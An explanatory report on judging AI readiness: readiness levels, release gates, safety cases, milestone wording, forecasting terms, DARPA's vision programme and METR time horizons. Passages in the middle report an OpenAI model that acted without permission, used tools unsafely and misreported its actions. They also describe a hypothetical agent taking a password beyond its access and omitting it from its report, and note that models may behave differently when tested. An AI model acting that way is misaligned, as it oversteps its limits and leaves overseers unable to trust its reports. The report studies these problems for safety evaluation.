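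The score measures how carefully a team checks its system, but it is weak evidence of how well the system works. An agent that repairs only 10 out of 100 bugs could get a high score if its developers automated every test. Still, a high score makes a readiness level easier to believe, because the team is more likely to notice when the system gets worse.

Neither method deals directly with how broad a claim is. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo did so in 2021 by plotting AI technologies on charts with readiness on one axis and generality on the other. Robot vacuum cleaners, for instance, have been ordinary products for years, but a robot that can clean any home from top to bottom would rate much lower on readiness. *RAIL* (2026), which describes an automatic classifier of AI readiness, concludes that a level has no clear meaning until someone fixes the scope of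 the capability. It also says that an assessor who hesitates between two neighbouring levels should choose the lower one, and that a new system doesn't inherit the level of a ready-made part inside it.

### Rating the bug-fixing agent

For unsupervised overnight work on the payments company's live code, an assessor following the Pentagon's software table might rate the agent as follows at three points in the project:

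| Stage | Evidence so far | Level | Evidence needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| June test | 70 of 100 held-out bugs repaired, all from small public libraries | 3 | Repairs of the company's own past bugs, on a copy of its code |
| Rehearsal | Several weeks of overnight work on a full copy of the payments system, with simulated payments, heavy load and some malicious bug reports | 6 | Work on the live code, with engineers approving every change |
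| Supervised trial | Three months on the live code, with every change approved by an engineer | 7 | A frozen final version that passes every test with no human approval, first on low-risk code |

The assessor rates the June result below level 4 because public libraries with thorough tests only partly represent the payments code. The result might otherwise deserve level 4, since the agent's parts work together.

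By the third stage, the agent may well be at level 8 or 9 for another use, drafting repairs for engineers to approve, because the trial is real service for that use. It is still only a test for unattended work, since the engineers were catching mistakes that nobody would catch at night. The most useful record from the three months may be the list of changes the engineers rejected.

Even at level 9, the company's main question would remain unanswered, because no level specifies a failure rate. An agent could perform well in service for a year and still have completed only a tenth of the 30,000 clean repairs that the company needs under the 3/*n* rule.

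### Objections and replies

Readiness levels rank maturity but don't measure how much work separates one level from the next, so arithmetic on them can mislead. Suppose one agent has two parts at level 5, and a rival has parts at levels 3 and 8. The rival has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. But if a part at level 3 needs 24 more months of work, a part at level 5 needs ten and a part at level 8 needs one, the rival has 25 months of work left and the first agent has 20. Lavin and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a system the level of its least mature part. That is safer than an average, but it doesn't show how many parts are lagging. To see that, a manager needs the level of each part.

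Rating a system by its lowest-rated part can still overrate it, because components that each work well may fail together, as the F-35's new processor and its software did for many months. Lavin and colleagues describe a milder case, an app for sorting recycling. The team started at level 4 because it had validated most of the components in other projects, but it then had to deal with problems caused by combining them. The Department of Defense describes separate scales for integration and for whole systems. One well-known method, which Brian Sauser and colleagues proposed in 2006, multiplies technology levels by integration levels, although the levels don't support such arithmetic. It is simpler to rate the assembled system as a single technology, using only tests of the whole system.

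Readiness ratings also vary between assessors because, according to GAO, scientists, programme managers and systems engineers each judge readiness in their own way. The Pentagon guidebook adds that contractors can be overly optimistic when they are trying to win funding. Independent assessors and written evidence help with both problems. An automatic classifier might also be more consistent than people, but it would have to work from the same documents, so its ratings would still be too optimistic if the documents were.

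Updates are a more serious difficulty for AI. If a change sends the agent back to level 7, and the tests for level 8 take four weeks, a team that retrains the agent every two weeks will never reach level 9. The team could keep a frozen version in service while it works on the next one, and rerun most of the tests automatically. Entanglement makes it risky to exempt small changes from the tests. A customer whose agent depends on another company's model needs a contract that keeps the version fixed, because an update to that model could otherwise lower the agent's level without the customer doing anything.

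Readiness levels seem to fail entirely for a general-purpose model, since people use it for everything from tax questions to chemistry and no test environment represents all of that. The usual reply is to rate each use rather than the model itself. For example, the payments company rates the agent on its own code and ignores how well the same model writes poetry. This works for a company with one defined use, but less well for the developer, who has to decide whether to release the model before knowing what people will do with it.

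OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff exposed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. In readiness-level terms, the earlier tests had left out some of the most stressing aspects of real use, which OpenAI identified only by putting the model to work. This is a reason to move from level 6 to level 7 with few users and close supervision.

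### Self-driving cars

The history of self-driving cars shows how long the last levels can take. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after just over seven miles. In October 2005 DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

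This was remarkable progress for 19 months, and people understandably expected driverless taxis soon. But the desert course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, and DARPA gave each team the route as a list of map coordinates two hours before the start. The race was a fairly demanding test of crossing a desert, but as evidence for a taxi service it was equivalent to a laboratory demonstration, at about readiness level 4.

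Companies then set dates that they missed. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people could experience self-driving cars within five years. General Motors planned a commercial service for 2019, but its Cruise subsidiary did not charge for driverless rides until 2022. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and it gave up the taxi business a year later. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Tesla's first service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a few cars, each with an employee in the passenger seat.

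In October 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in suburbs of Phoenix. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. A few months earlier, the Chinese company Baidu had reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week. People who said in 2020 that the technology would never leave the demonstration stage were also wrong.

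Rare events explain much of the gap. About one American dies on the roads per 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than this. That distance is about two million times the length of the 2005 race. Waymo had published results for 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. Less severe crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. Waymo's own analysis found about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

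Waymo's taxis are at level 9 in the parts of cities where they operate, but would rate lower on a snowy mountain road. Even inside those areas, conditions can change. Very few of Waymo's millions of successful rides had been through a blackout when a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

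### Release gates and safety cases

A readiness level describes what has already happened. Someone still has to decide whether the system may go into service, and many developers do this with release gates, which are points a system can't pass until it meets conditions written in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" capability needs them during development too. A more capable model therefore has to meet more conditions before release, which reverses the usual relation between progress and readiness.

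Reviewers at a gate need a way to judge whether the evidence is enough, and safety-critical industries often use a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

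For the bug-fixing agent, the main claim might be that unattended work will cause a serious payments outage less than once in ten years. Suppose the agent makes 50 changes a night, or 18,250 a year, and the supporting claims are:

- At most 1 per cent of the changes are harmful, according to the supervised trial. That makes about 183 a year.
- The automatic checks stop 95 per cent of harmful changes, according to a test in which engineers planted bad ones. About nine a year get through.
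- The system that undoes bad changes works 99 times in 100, according to regular drills. That leaves 0.09 outages a year, or one in 11 years.

The argument only just supports the claim, but a critic can check its steps, which would be impossible if the company stated only that the agent is at level 8. For example, the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If one in ten of the harmful changes that get through also breaks the system for undoing them, the company should expect about one outage a year.

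*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make about catastrophic risk from AI into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy despite being able to do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it becomes unavailable as models improve. Developers then have to rely more on control and trustworthiness, for which evidence is harder to get because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

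A safety case can also become paperwork for a decision people have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people who compiled it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had been in service for over 30 years. That record put the aircraft firmly at level 9, but it also made them less careful. An independent reviewer whose job is to find flaws in the argument gives some protection against this.

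### OpenAI's proposal and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began to apply gates to training itself in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model reliably acts as its developers intend. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. A schedule for such a model therefore needs to include time and compute for gathering safety evidence, which may be on the critical path.

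On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend manual checks of the training data, tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend that developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold at which this recognition blocks further progress. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, not deployment, so they don't give a customer a safety case for any use.

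A day earlier, the press had reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it was also more likely to carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe, and less reliable in describing what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

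GPT-6.1 Astra was progress by a milestone based on completed tasks, but it would have been a step back for the payments company. An agent that can't reach a database it needs should stop and ask. A more persistent agent may look for a password in the company's files, finish the repair and leave the password out of its report. The persistent agent would score higher on a test that counted only repairs. Jain described persistence and staying within limits as a trade-off. Training for one may tend to weaken the other, though OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

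OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly good evidence that its release gate worked, because shelving a flagship model a few weeks before launch is expensive. It is weaker evidence of how strict the gate is. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations that the original report did not name. Without knowing the tests and the pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly, or whether the previous model passed comfortably.

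In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a fuller procedure with three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. These stages correspond roughly to the relevant environment, the operational environment and full service on the older scale. OpenAI also says that it has introduced safety cases and that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra while it needs more time. The reviewers it names are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a customer who wants an outside opinion on whether a model is ready still has to arrange one.

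## What makes an AI milestone verifiable?

An outside reviewer can judge whether a team has reached a milestone only if the milestone is worded precisely enough. Steve Newman's *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023) recommends milestones that are clearly defined and easy to evaluate, indicate real effects on the economy and society, and bear directly on the question of interest. They should also have no "degenerate solutions", or ways of reaching them that miss their point.

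Real economic effects are too much to ask of every milestone, because a team needs earlier signs of progress too. Newman's list also leaves out a practical condition, which is that someone must have the evidence when the date arrives. For a project or a forecast, four tests then matter most:

- Two informed judges with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.
- Reaching the milestone would help to answer the question people care about.
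- Nobody can reach it by a trivial route.
- The evidence will exist on the date, and the judges will be able to see it.

A team can try the first test in advance with made-up results. For example, it can ask two colleagues whether the milestone would be met if the bug-fixing agent repaired 70 of its 100 bugs in June but an engineer had to restart it twice. If they disagree, the team should reword the milestone before June.

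### Proxies and empty successes

Early computer scientists thought chess was a good test of whether a machine could reason, because playing it seemed to require reasoning and anyone could see who had won. Newman points out that a machine could play well by mechanically searching through possible moves and rating positions with some rules of thumb. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, no informed judge disputed the score. But the machine could only play chess, so its win was weak evidence of reasoning in general. Newman makes the same complaint about the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed even though it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning needed to practise law.

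His example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of stories, poems and imagined conversations written by a simple program called Racter and published in 1984. It would have met the milestone "the first published book by an AI", although it was interesting only because a computer had written it. Milestones about the first time something happens are especially vulnerable to degenerate solutions, since one fluke or stunt is enough to meet them. If the bug-fixing team promised that its agent would "contribute to open-source software", correcting one spelling mistake would fulfil that promise.

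Newman therefore prefers real tasks that people pay for. He notes that progress on games and exams has often beaten expectations, whereas self-driving cars have taken longer than people predicted. But real tasks have a problem he calls self-pollution. Suppose a project has 100 open bug reports, and users run an agent that fixes 60 of them. The next year, a better agent fixes 10 of the remaining 40, so the success rate falls from 60 to 25 per cent even though the agents have improved.

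One way around this, which Newman credits to David Glazer, is to count the closed reports that AI resolved without human help. That figure arrives late and combines all AI tools, so it can't be used to grade a new agent. Someone could also test agents on a fixed set of old reports, but the solutions may leak into training data. Only two milestones seem to Newman to meet all his conditions: excelling in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and having a robot do the laundry in a house it has never seen. Even the Putnam is doubtful, because it is a proxy for mathematical research, much as the bar exam is for legal work.

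### Rewriting a vague prediction

Two people could watch the same events for the next two years and still disagree about whether the prediction "AI can do a software engineer's job by 2028" had come true.

A job can't be marked right or wrong, so the first step is to replace it with a sample of tasks. Suppose ten companies let an auditor draw 300 tasks from their private records. If every task were equally likely to be drawn, most of the sample would be short tasks. If 80 of every 100 tasks take one hour and the other 20 take 20 hours each, an agent that can do only the short ones completes 80 per cent of the tasks but only 17 per cent of the work. The auditor should therefore draw tasks in proportion to the hours they took. The records should come from early 2022, before AI coding tools were common, so that the use of AI hasn't removed easy tasks from them or shortened the recorded hours.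 The drawback is that the milestone then covers an engineer's job as it was in 2022. A company that has since let an AI developer train on its code can't take part.

"Can do" doesn't specify a success rate. Suppose the milestone requires the agent to succeed on 240 of the 300 tasks, or 80 per cent, and a task counts as a success if two of the company's engineers approve the change without knowing who wrote it. The auditor mixes in the original human changes for comparison. The agent's 80 per cent is close to human performance if the engineers approve only 85 per cent of the human changes, but not if they approve 99 per cent. An agent could also reach the threshold by luck. One that would succeed on 78 per cent of all such tasks has about a one-in-five chance of reaching 240. A larger sample would reduce that chance but cost more.

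The milestone must also limit the help and money the agent gets. Otherwise a developer could run the agent a thousand times on each task and have an engineer pick the best attempt. The agent may ask up to three questions per task, since a new colleague could ask questions too, but the answers may not contain code. It must finish within the number of hours the engineer originally took, and may spend $50 for each of those hours, including on failed attempts. A 20-hour task therefore has a budget of $1,000.

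The harness can matter as much as any of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments, all of which people can solve. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent with a standard harness used for every developer's model, and 95 per cent with a harness its developer built to manage what stays in the model's context. Both sides of a bet that "an AI will score 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 this year" could claim to have won.

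Both numbers would be correct. The first would be better for comparing developers, because all their models would work under the same conditions. The second would be closer to what a customer gets, if the developer's harness comes with the product. A milestone has to specify which number it uses, and it helps to know whether the developer built its harness for general use or with the test in mind.

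The software engineering milestone concerns what companies can buy, so it allows any harness as long as both it and the model are on general sale. Both must stay the same throughout the test, or the developer could fix the agent after seeing the first hundred tasks. A milestone for what AI laboratories can do in private would allow unreleased models, but verifying it would depend on evidence from the laboratories.

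That leaves the deadline and the disputes. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. The finished milestone might read:

> By 31 December 2028, an auditor named in advance publishes the results of testing one AI agent on 300 software tasks. The tasks were drawn from ten companies' private records for January to June 2022, in proportion to the hours they originally took. The model and harness were on general sale by 1 October 2028, and nobody changed either during the test. The only human help the agent received on each task was answers to at most three questions, and the answers contained no code. The agent took no longer than the engineer who originally did the task, and spent no more than $50 per hour of that engineer's time, counting failed attempts. On at least 240 tasks, two of the company's engineers approved the change without knowing who had written it. Three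 people named in advance settle disputes by majority within 30 days, and follow the milestone's wording even if they think its writers meant something else. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the result is "untested".

The last sentence matters because without it a sceptic would win whenever nobody checked. Somebody also has to pay for the check. If two reviewers each spend an hour on each of the agent's 300 changes and the 300 originals, the reviewing takes 1,200 hours, or $120,000 at $100 an hour.

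The new wording also leaves out deciding what to build, training junior colleagues and answering the phone when the system fails at night. An agent that reached the milestone would have shown that it can complete most of an engineer's assigned tasks, and people should describe the result that way instead of using the original headline.

### Partial credit

A pass/fail milestone suits decisions such as whether to pay a contractor or who has won a bet. It is a crude measure of progress, because if the threshold is 240 tasks, an agent that completes 239 fails just like one that completes 12. Publishing the number of tasks completed takes no extra work. If agents completed 60, then 130, then 190 tasks in successive tests, nobody should be surprised when one reaches 240.

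Partial credit gives points for unfinished tasks. If every task has ten checkpoints, one agent might pass nine of them on every task, while another passes all ten on 60 per cent of the tasks and none on the rest. The first agent scores 90 per cent with partial credit and 0 per cent without it, while the second scores 60 per cent either way. The payments company would prefer the second, because an engineer would have to finish every task the first one started. A developer might be more excited by the first, because it could be missing only one skill needed to complete every task. Partial credit is useful mainly for showing this kind of progress before an agent can complete any tasks.

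Partial credit can also overstate an agent's ability. Early steps are often easy, and opening the right file may earn as many points as finding the bug. An agent that fills in a payment form correctly but sends the money to the wrong account has completed most of the steps, yet it leaves the user worse off than if it had done nothing. A test report should therefore include the score of an agent that makes only trivial moves, so that readers know how many points can be earned without skill.

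OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, has both a full-completion score and a partial score, so "50 per cent on OSWorld 2.0" is as incomplete a milestone as "90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" until someone specifies which score counts. The two scores together are more informative than either alone. For example, if an agent had a partial score of 60 and a full-completion score of 10, the finished tasks would account for 10 of the 60 points. The other 50 would come from the 90 per cent of tasks it left unfinished, so it must have earned about 56 per cent of the credit on those tasks on average.

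### Milestones in expert surveys

The best-known list of AI milestones comes from surveys of researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2016 they asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They later repeated the survey with more people and a few more tasks.

Some of the items are worded carefully. The Go item requires a system to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. That rules out the method of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion after practising on millions of games against itself. The laundry item requires a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee, so a judge can compare the robot with a person.

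Other items are weaker. One requires an AI to write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, but a book could sell well because an AI wrote it, the same problem as with Racter. Another requires a system to write readable Python code for a simple sorting algorithm, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples. Current models write such code easily, but their training data contains many copies of it. Judges could therefore disagree about whether AI reached this milestone years ago or has yet to be tested on it.

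The surveys also defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. This definition suits a survey about technical possibility because it keeps commercial interest from affecting the answer. But it makes the milestone much harder to verify, since a task can become feasible without anyone doing it. Grace and colleagues wanted to learn what researchers expected, so the wording only had to be clear enough for respondents to understand it in roughly the same way. Grading the answers later requires stricter terms.

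### When a named test disappears

Forecasting sites have to write stricter terms because they score their users. On one of them, Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed a question that had attracted about 1,700 forecasters by late 2025. Our World in Data (2023) reproduces the terms. A single, unified software system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
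- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, having trained on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

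This is far more precise than "weakly general AI", and time has still damaged each of the four conditions in a different way.

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges conversed with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. It was last held in 2019, a few months before the Metaculus question opened, and no program ever won the silver prize. The question remained usable because the words "of the kind" allow a similar test to count. But Metaculus had to decide what "similar" meant, and settled on an adversarial test in which reasonably well-informed judges try to expose the machine.

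The Winograd challenge's designers wanted questions that a system could not answer from statistics about large collections of text. Cohn, writing for the OECD, notes that statistics turned out to be far more successful at it than anticipated. Judges can still agree on the score, but it is now much weaker evidence of understanding than the question's author presumably hoped.

Naming the years of the SAT was wise, since the exam moved from paper to computer in 2024. But the limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data has become less useful. Old exams and their solutions are all over the web, and developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can't check whether a model meets the limit.

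The Atari condition has held up best. In 2018 a program called Go-Explore beat the game, but it used far more than 100 hours of play, so the time limit excluded brute force, as intended. But few companies have a commercial reason to run this test on a new model.

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, saying that only the Atari game was left of the question's four conditions. He said that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 the SAT. The question requires a single system, and these are three different models, though a newer model could very likely manage both the Winograd challenge and the SAT. The claim about the Turing test is more doubtful. In the best-known study of GPT-4.5, students and online workers talked to it for five minutes, and someone applying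 the question's terms strictly could object that these participants were not well informed enough. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had argued that the Turing test would be the hardest condition because it is the only adversarial one, but if Mollick is right, AI has met it before the condition based on the Atari game, which dates from 1984.

Under the terms, either a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers counts, and the question's author and two experts settle disputes by vote. The vote guarantees an answer, but forecasters then have to predict how three people will read the terms as well as what AI will do. Changing the terms later would be unfair to people who had already made forecasts. It is better to include a replacement rule from the start. For example, if a test is discontinued, a named panel could have 90 days to choose the nearest equivalent,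 and the question would be cancelled if there is none.

A developer could still meet the conditions with a system that isn't general in any useful sense, by training a single network on these four tasks and little else, and having it explain its answers well enough to count as unified. No company seems to have considered this worth doing.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

People outside a project wrote the Metaculus terms, and a badly worded question wastes only forecasters' time. A funder's milestones can change the work itself. DARPA began Strategic Computing in 1983, and *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes it as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort to advance machine intelligence. The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support. Roland and Shiman never got complete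 access to DARPA's files, but they interviewed many of the people involved.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would not pay for a "technology base" without understandable applications that had target dates. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought it was somewhat futile to name specific products in advance, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper won, and one of the applications was the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), a robot scout for the army that would navigate by camera.

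Clinton Kelly, who organised the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He found their answers too cautious and added about 20 per cent. The researchers objected, and they compromised on a schedule that he thought too easy and they thought too hard. The 1983 plan called for 10 km/h on roads in 1985 and 80 km/h by 1990, according to the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002). *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) listed a target for each year, with a top speed of 50 km/h for 1990. The table compares these targets with the results that Roland and Shiman report.

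| Year | Target listed in 1985 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km on a paved road at up to 10 km/h | 1 km in May at about 3.5 km/h; a test at up to 10 km/h passed in November |
| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding small fixed obstacles | A successful road demonstration in June, with obstacle avoidance still to come |
| 1987 | 5 km across open desert at up to 5 km/h, identifying soil and plants | A first cross-country drive in summer; in November, a road test at up to 20 km/h, passing plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |
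| 1988–1990 | Longer routes by road and across country, at up to 50 km/h on roads | DARPA dropped the milestones |

DARPA added the first demonstration at short notice, perhaps with congressional budget hearings in mind. On 31 May 1985 the vehicle drove along a road near Denver in front of 80 military and academic officials, according to Lockheed Martin, whose predecessor Martin Marietta built it. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds. The rules let it drive without its camera for up to a quarter of the way, and it used the camera to steer for 870 metres, or 86 per cent. Leighty and Lane give its speed as 5 km/h, which doesn't match the recorded distance and time.

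The ALV did well at each formal demonstration even though the programme was falling behind schedule. It first avoided obstacles at a formal demonstration in November 1987, a year after the date on the 1985 list and at less than half the listed speed. The requirements for each demonstration had shifted to match the progress of the work, like the "rubber baselines" that GAO warns about. "Up to 20 km/h" is also a poor target, because a vehicle can meet it by reaching 20 km/h for only a moment. The ALV averaged 14 km/h in the 1987 test.

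Roland and Shiman call their account of these years "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". Martin Marietta had so little time before the first event that it bought mostly standard parts. Low sun, tree shadows or dirt on the road could cause errors in its vision software. A general solution would have taken patient research, but under pressure from the schedule, the company's engineers concentrated on what the next demonstration required. One program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its developers couldn't test it in a car park. Speed targets also pushed aside research best done slowly, such as finding better ways to divide an image into its parts.

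The ALV was also supposed to let university researchers test their ideas, but it was rarely available because the engineers made more than 400 test runs in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration alone. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, therefore backed a cheaper vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, called Navlab, which had no public demonstrations to prepare for. In its early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. A successor later reached 62 miles per hour on a highway, using neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted. Early speed was a poor guide to which project would go further. The successor had the benefit of several more years of work and better computers, though, so its speed doesn't prove that the slower approach was superior.

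On 6 November 1987, the day after the ALV's best formal performance, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but said their work was "too much demo-driven", and that they spent much of their effort looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration. DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle the following April, after spending over $13 million on the first phase.

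Cooper's argument deserves some weight. Promising applications by set dates helped DARPA win the budget that paid for the vision research. Ohlander had doubted the schedule but accepted that testing ideas on a real vehicle would expose their faults sooner, as it did with the trouble caused by shadows and sunlight. The programme's targets for speech recognition caused no such damage, and researchers met them, partly because computers got faster.

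Another application, planning software for the navy, fared much better. Its developers installed a test version next to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, where naval officers tried it on the same data that the real command centre received. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 the software had cut some planning work from 15 hours to 90 minutes. Its demonstrations tested it on the job for which the navy wanted it. The army had never asked for a robot scout, so even a perfect run past the plastic bins would not have shown that the robot met a need the army had. Planning software was also an easier problem than vision, which probably explains part of the difference.

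## What do benchmark scores and task lengths show about readiness?

Most of the public evidence about an AI model consists of benchmark scores. A score of 80 per cent means little by itself, since the model may be very good or the test may be easy. METR has tried to express scores in a unit that people understand, the time a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can do.

### Task length as a unit

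*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the original set ranged in length from one second to 16 hours.

METR first hires professionals to do the tasks, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

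P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × log₂(H / *t*)))

- P is the chance that the agent completes a task.
- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- H is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals H, the logarithm is zero and P is one half.
- *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, makes a convenient example, although newer models have long overtaken it. On METR's original tasks its horizon was 289 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings. The slope *s* is therefore 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405, which means that halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The same curve gives a task length for any success rate:

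| Success rate | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 99.99% | 2.5 thousandths of a second |

The payments company wants the success rate in the last row, but the task length there is absurd, because nobody does a task in a few thousandths of a second. The 99 per cent figure is also weak. METR doesn't publish a figure for 99 per cent because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would change the result. If one task in 50 has a faulty test, an agent that doesn't cheat can't reach 99 per cent.

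The curve is probably too pessimistic about short tasks as well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of March 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes. The curve for Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, gives it only a 92 per cent chance of completing a four-minute task. A logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, and results on longer tasks largely determine both. The true task length for 99 per cent success could well be minutes, but that is a guess. The company would have to test the agent on its own short tasks to find out.

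Changing the success rate can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 173 minutes, shorter than Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was slightly longer. A customer who needed reliable work on small tasks therefore had some reason to prefer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. That is encouraging for a customer who can identify the tasks in the first group and give the agent only those.

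### How far the measurements reach

A model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, partly because the new tasks had a different mix of difficulty.

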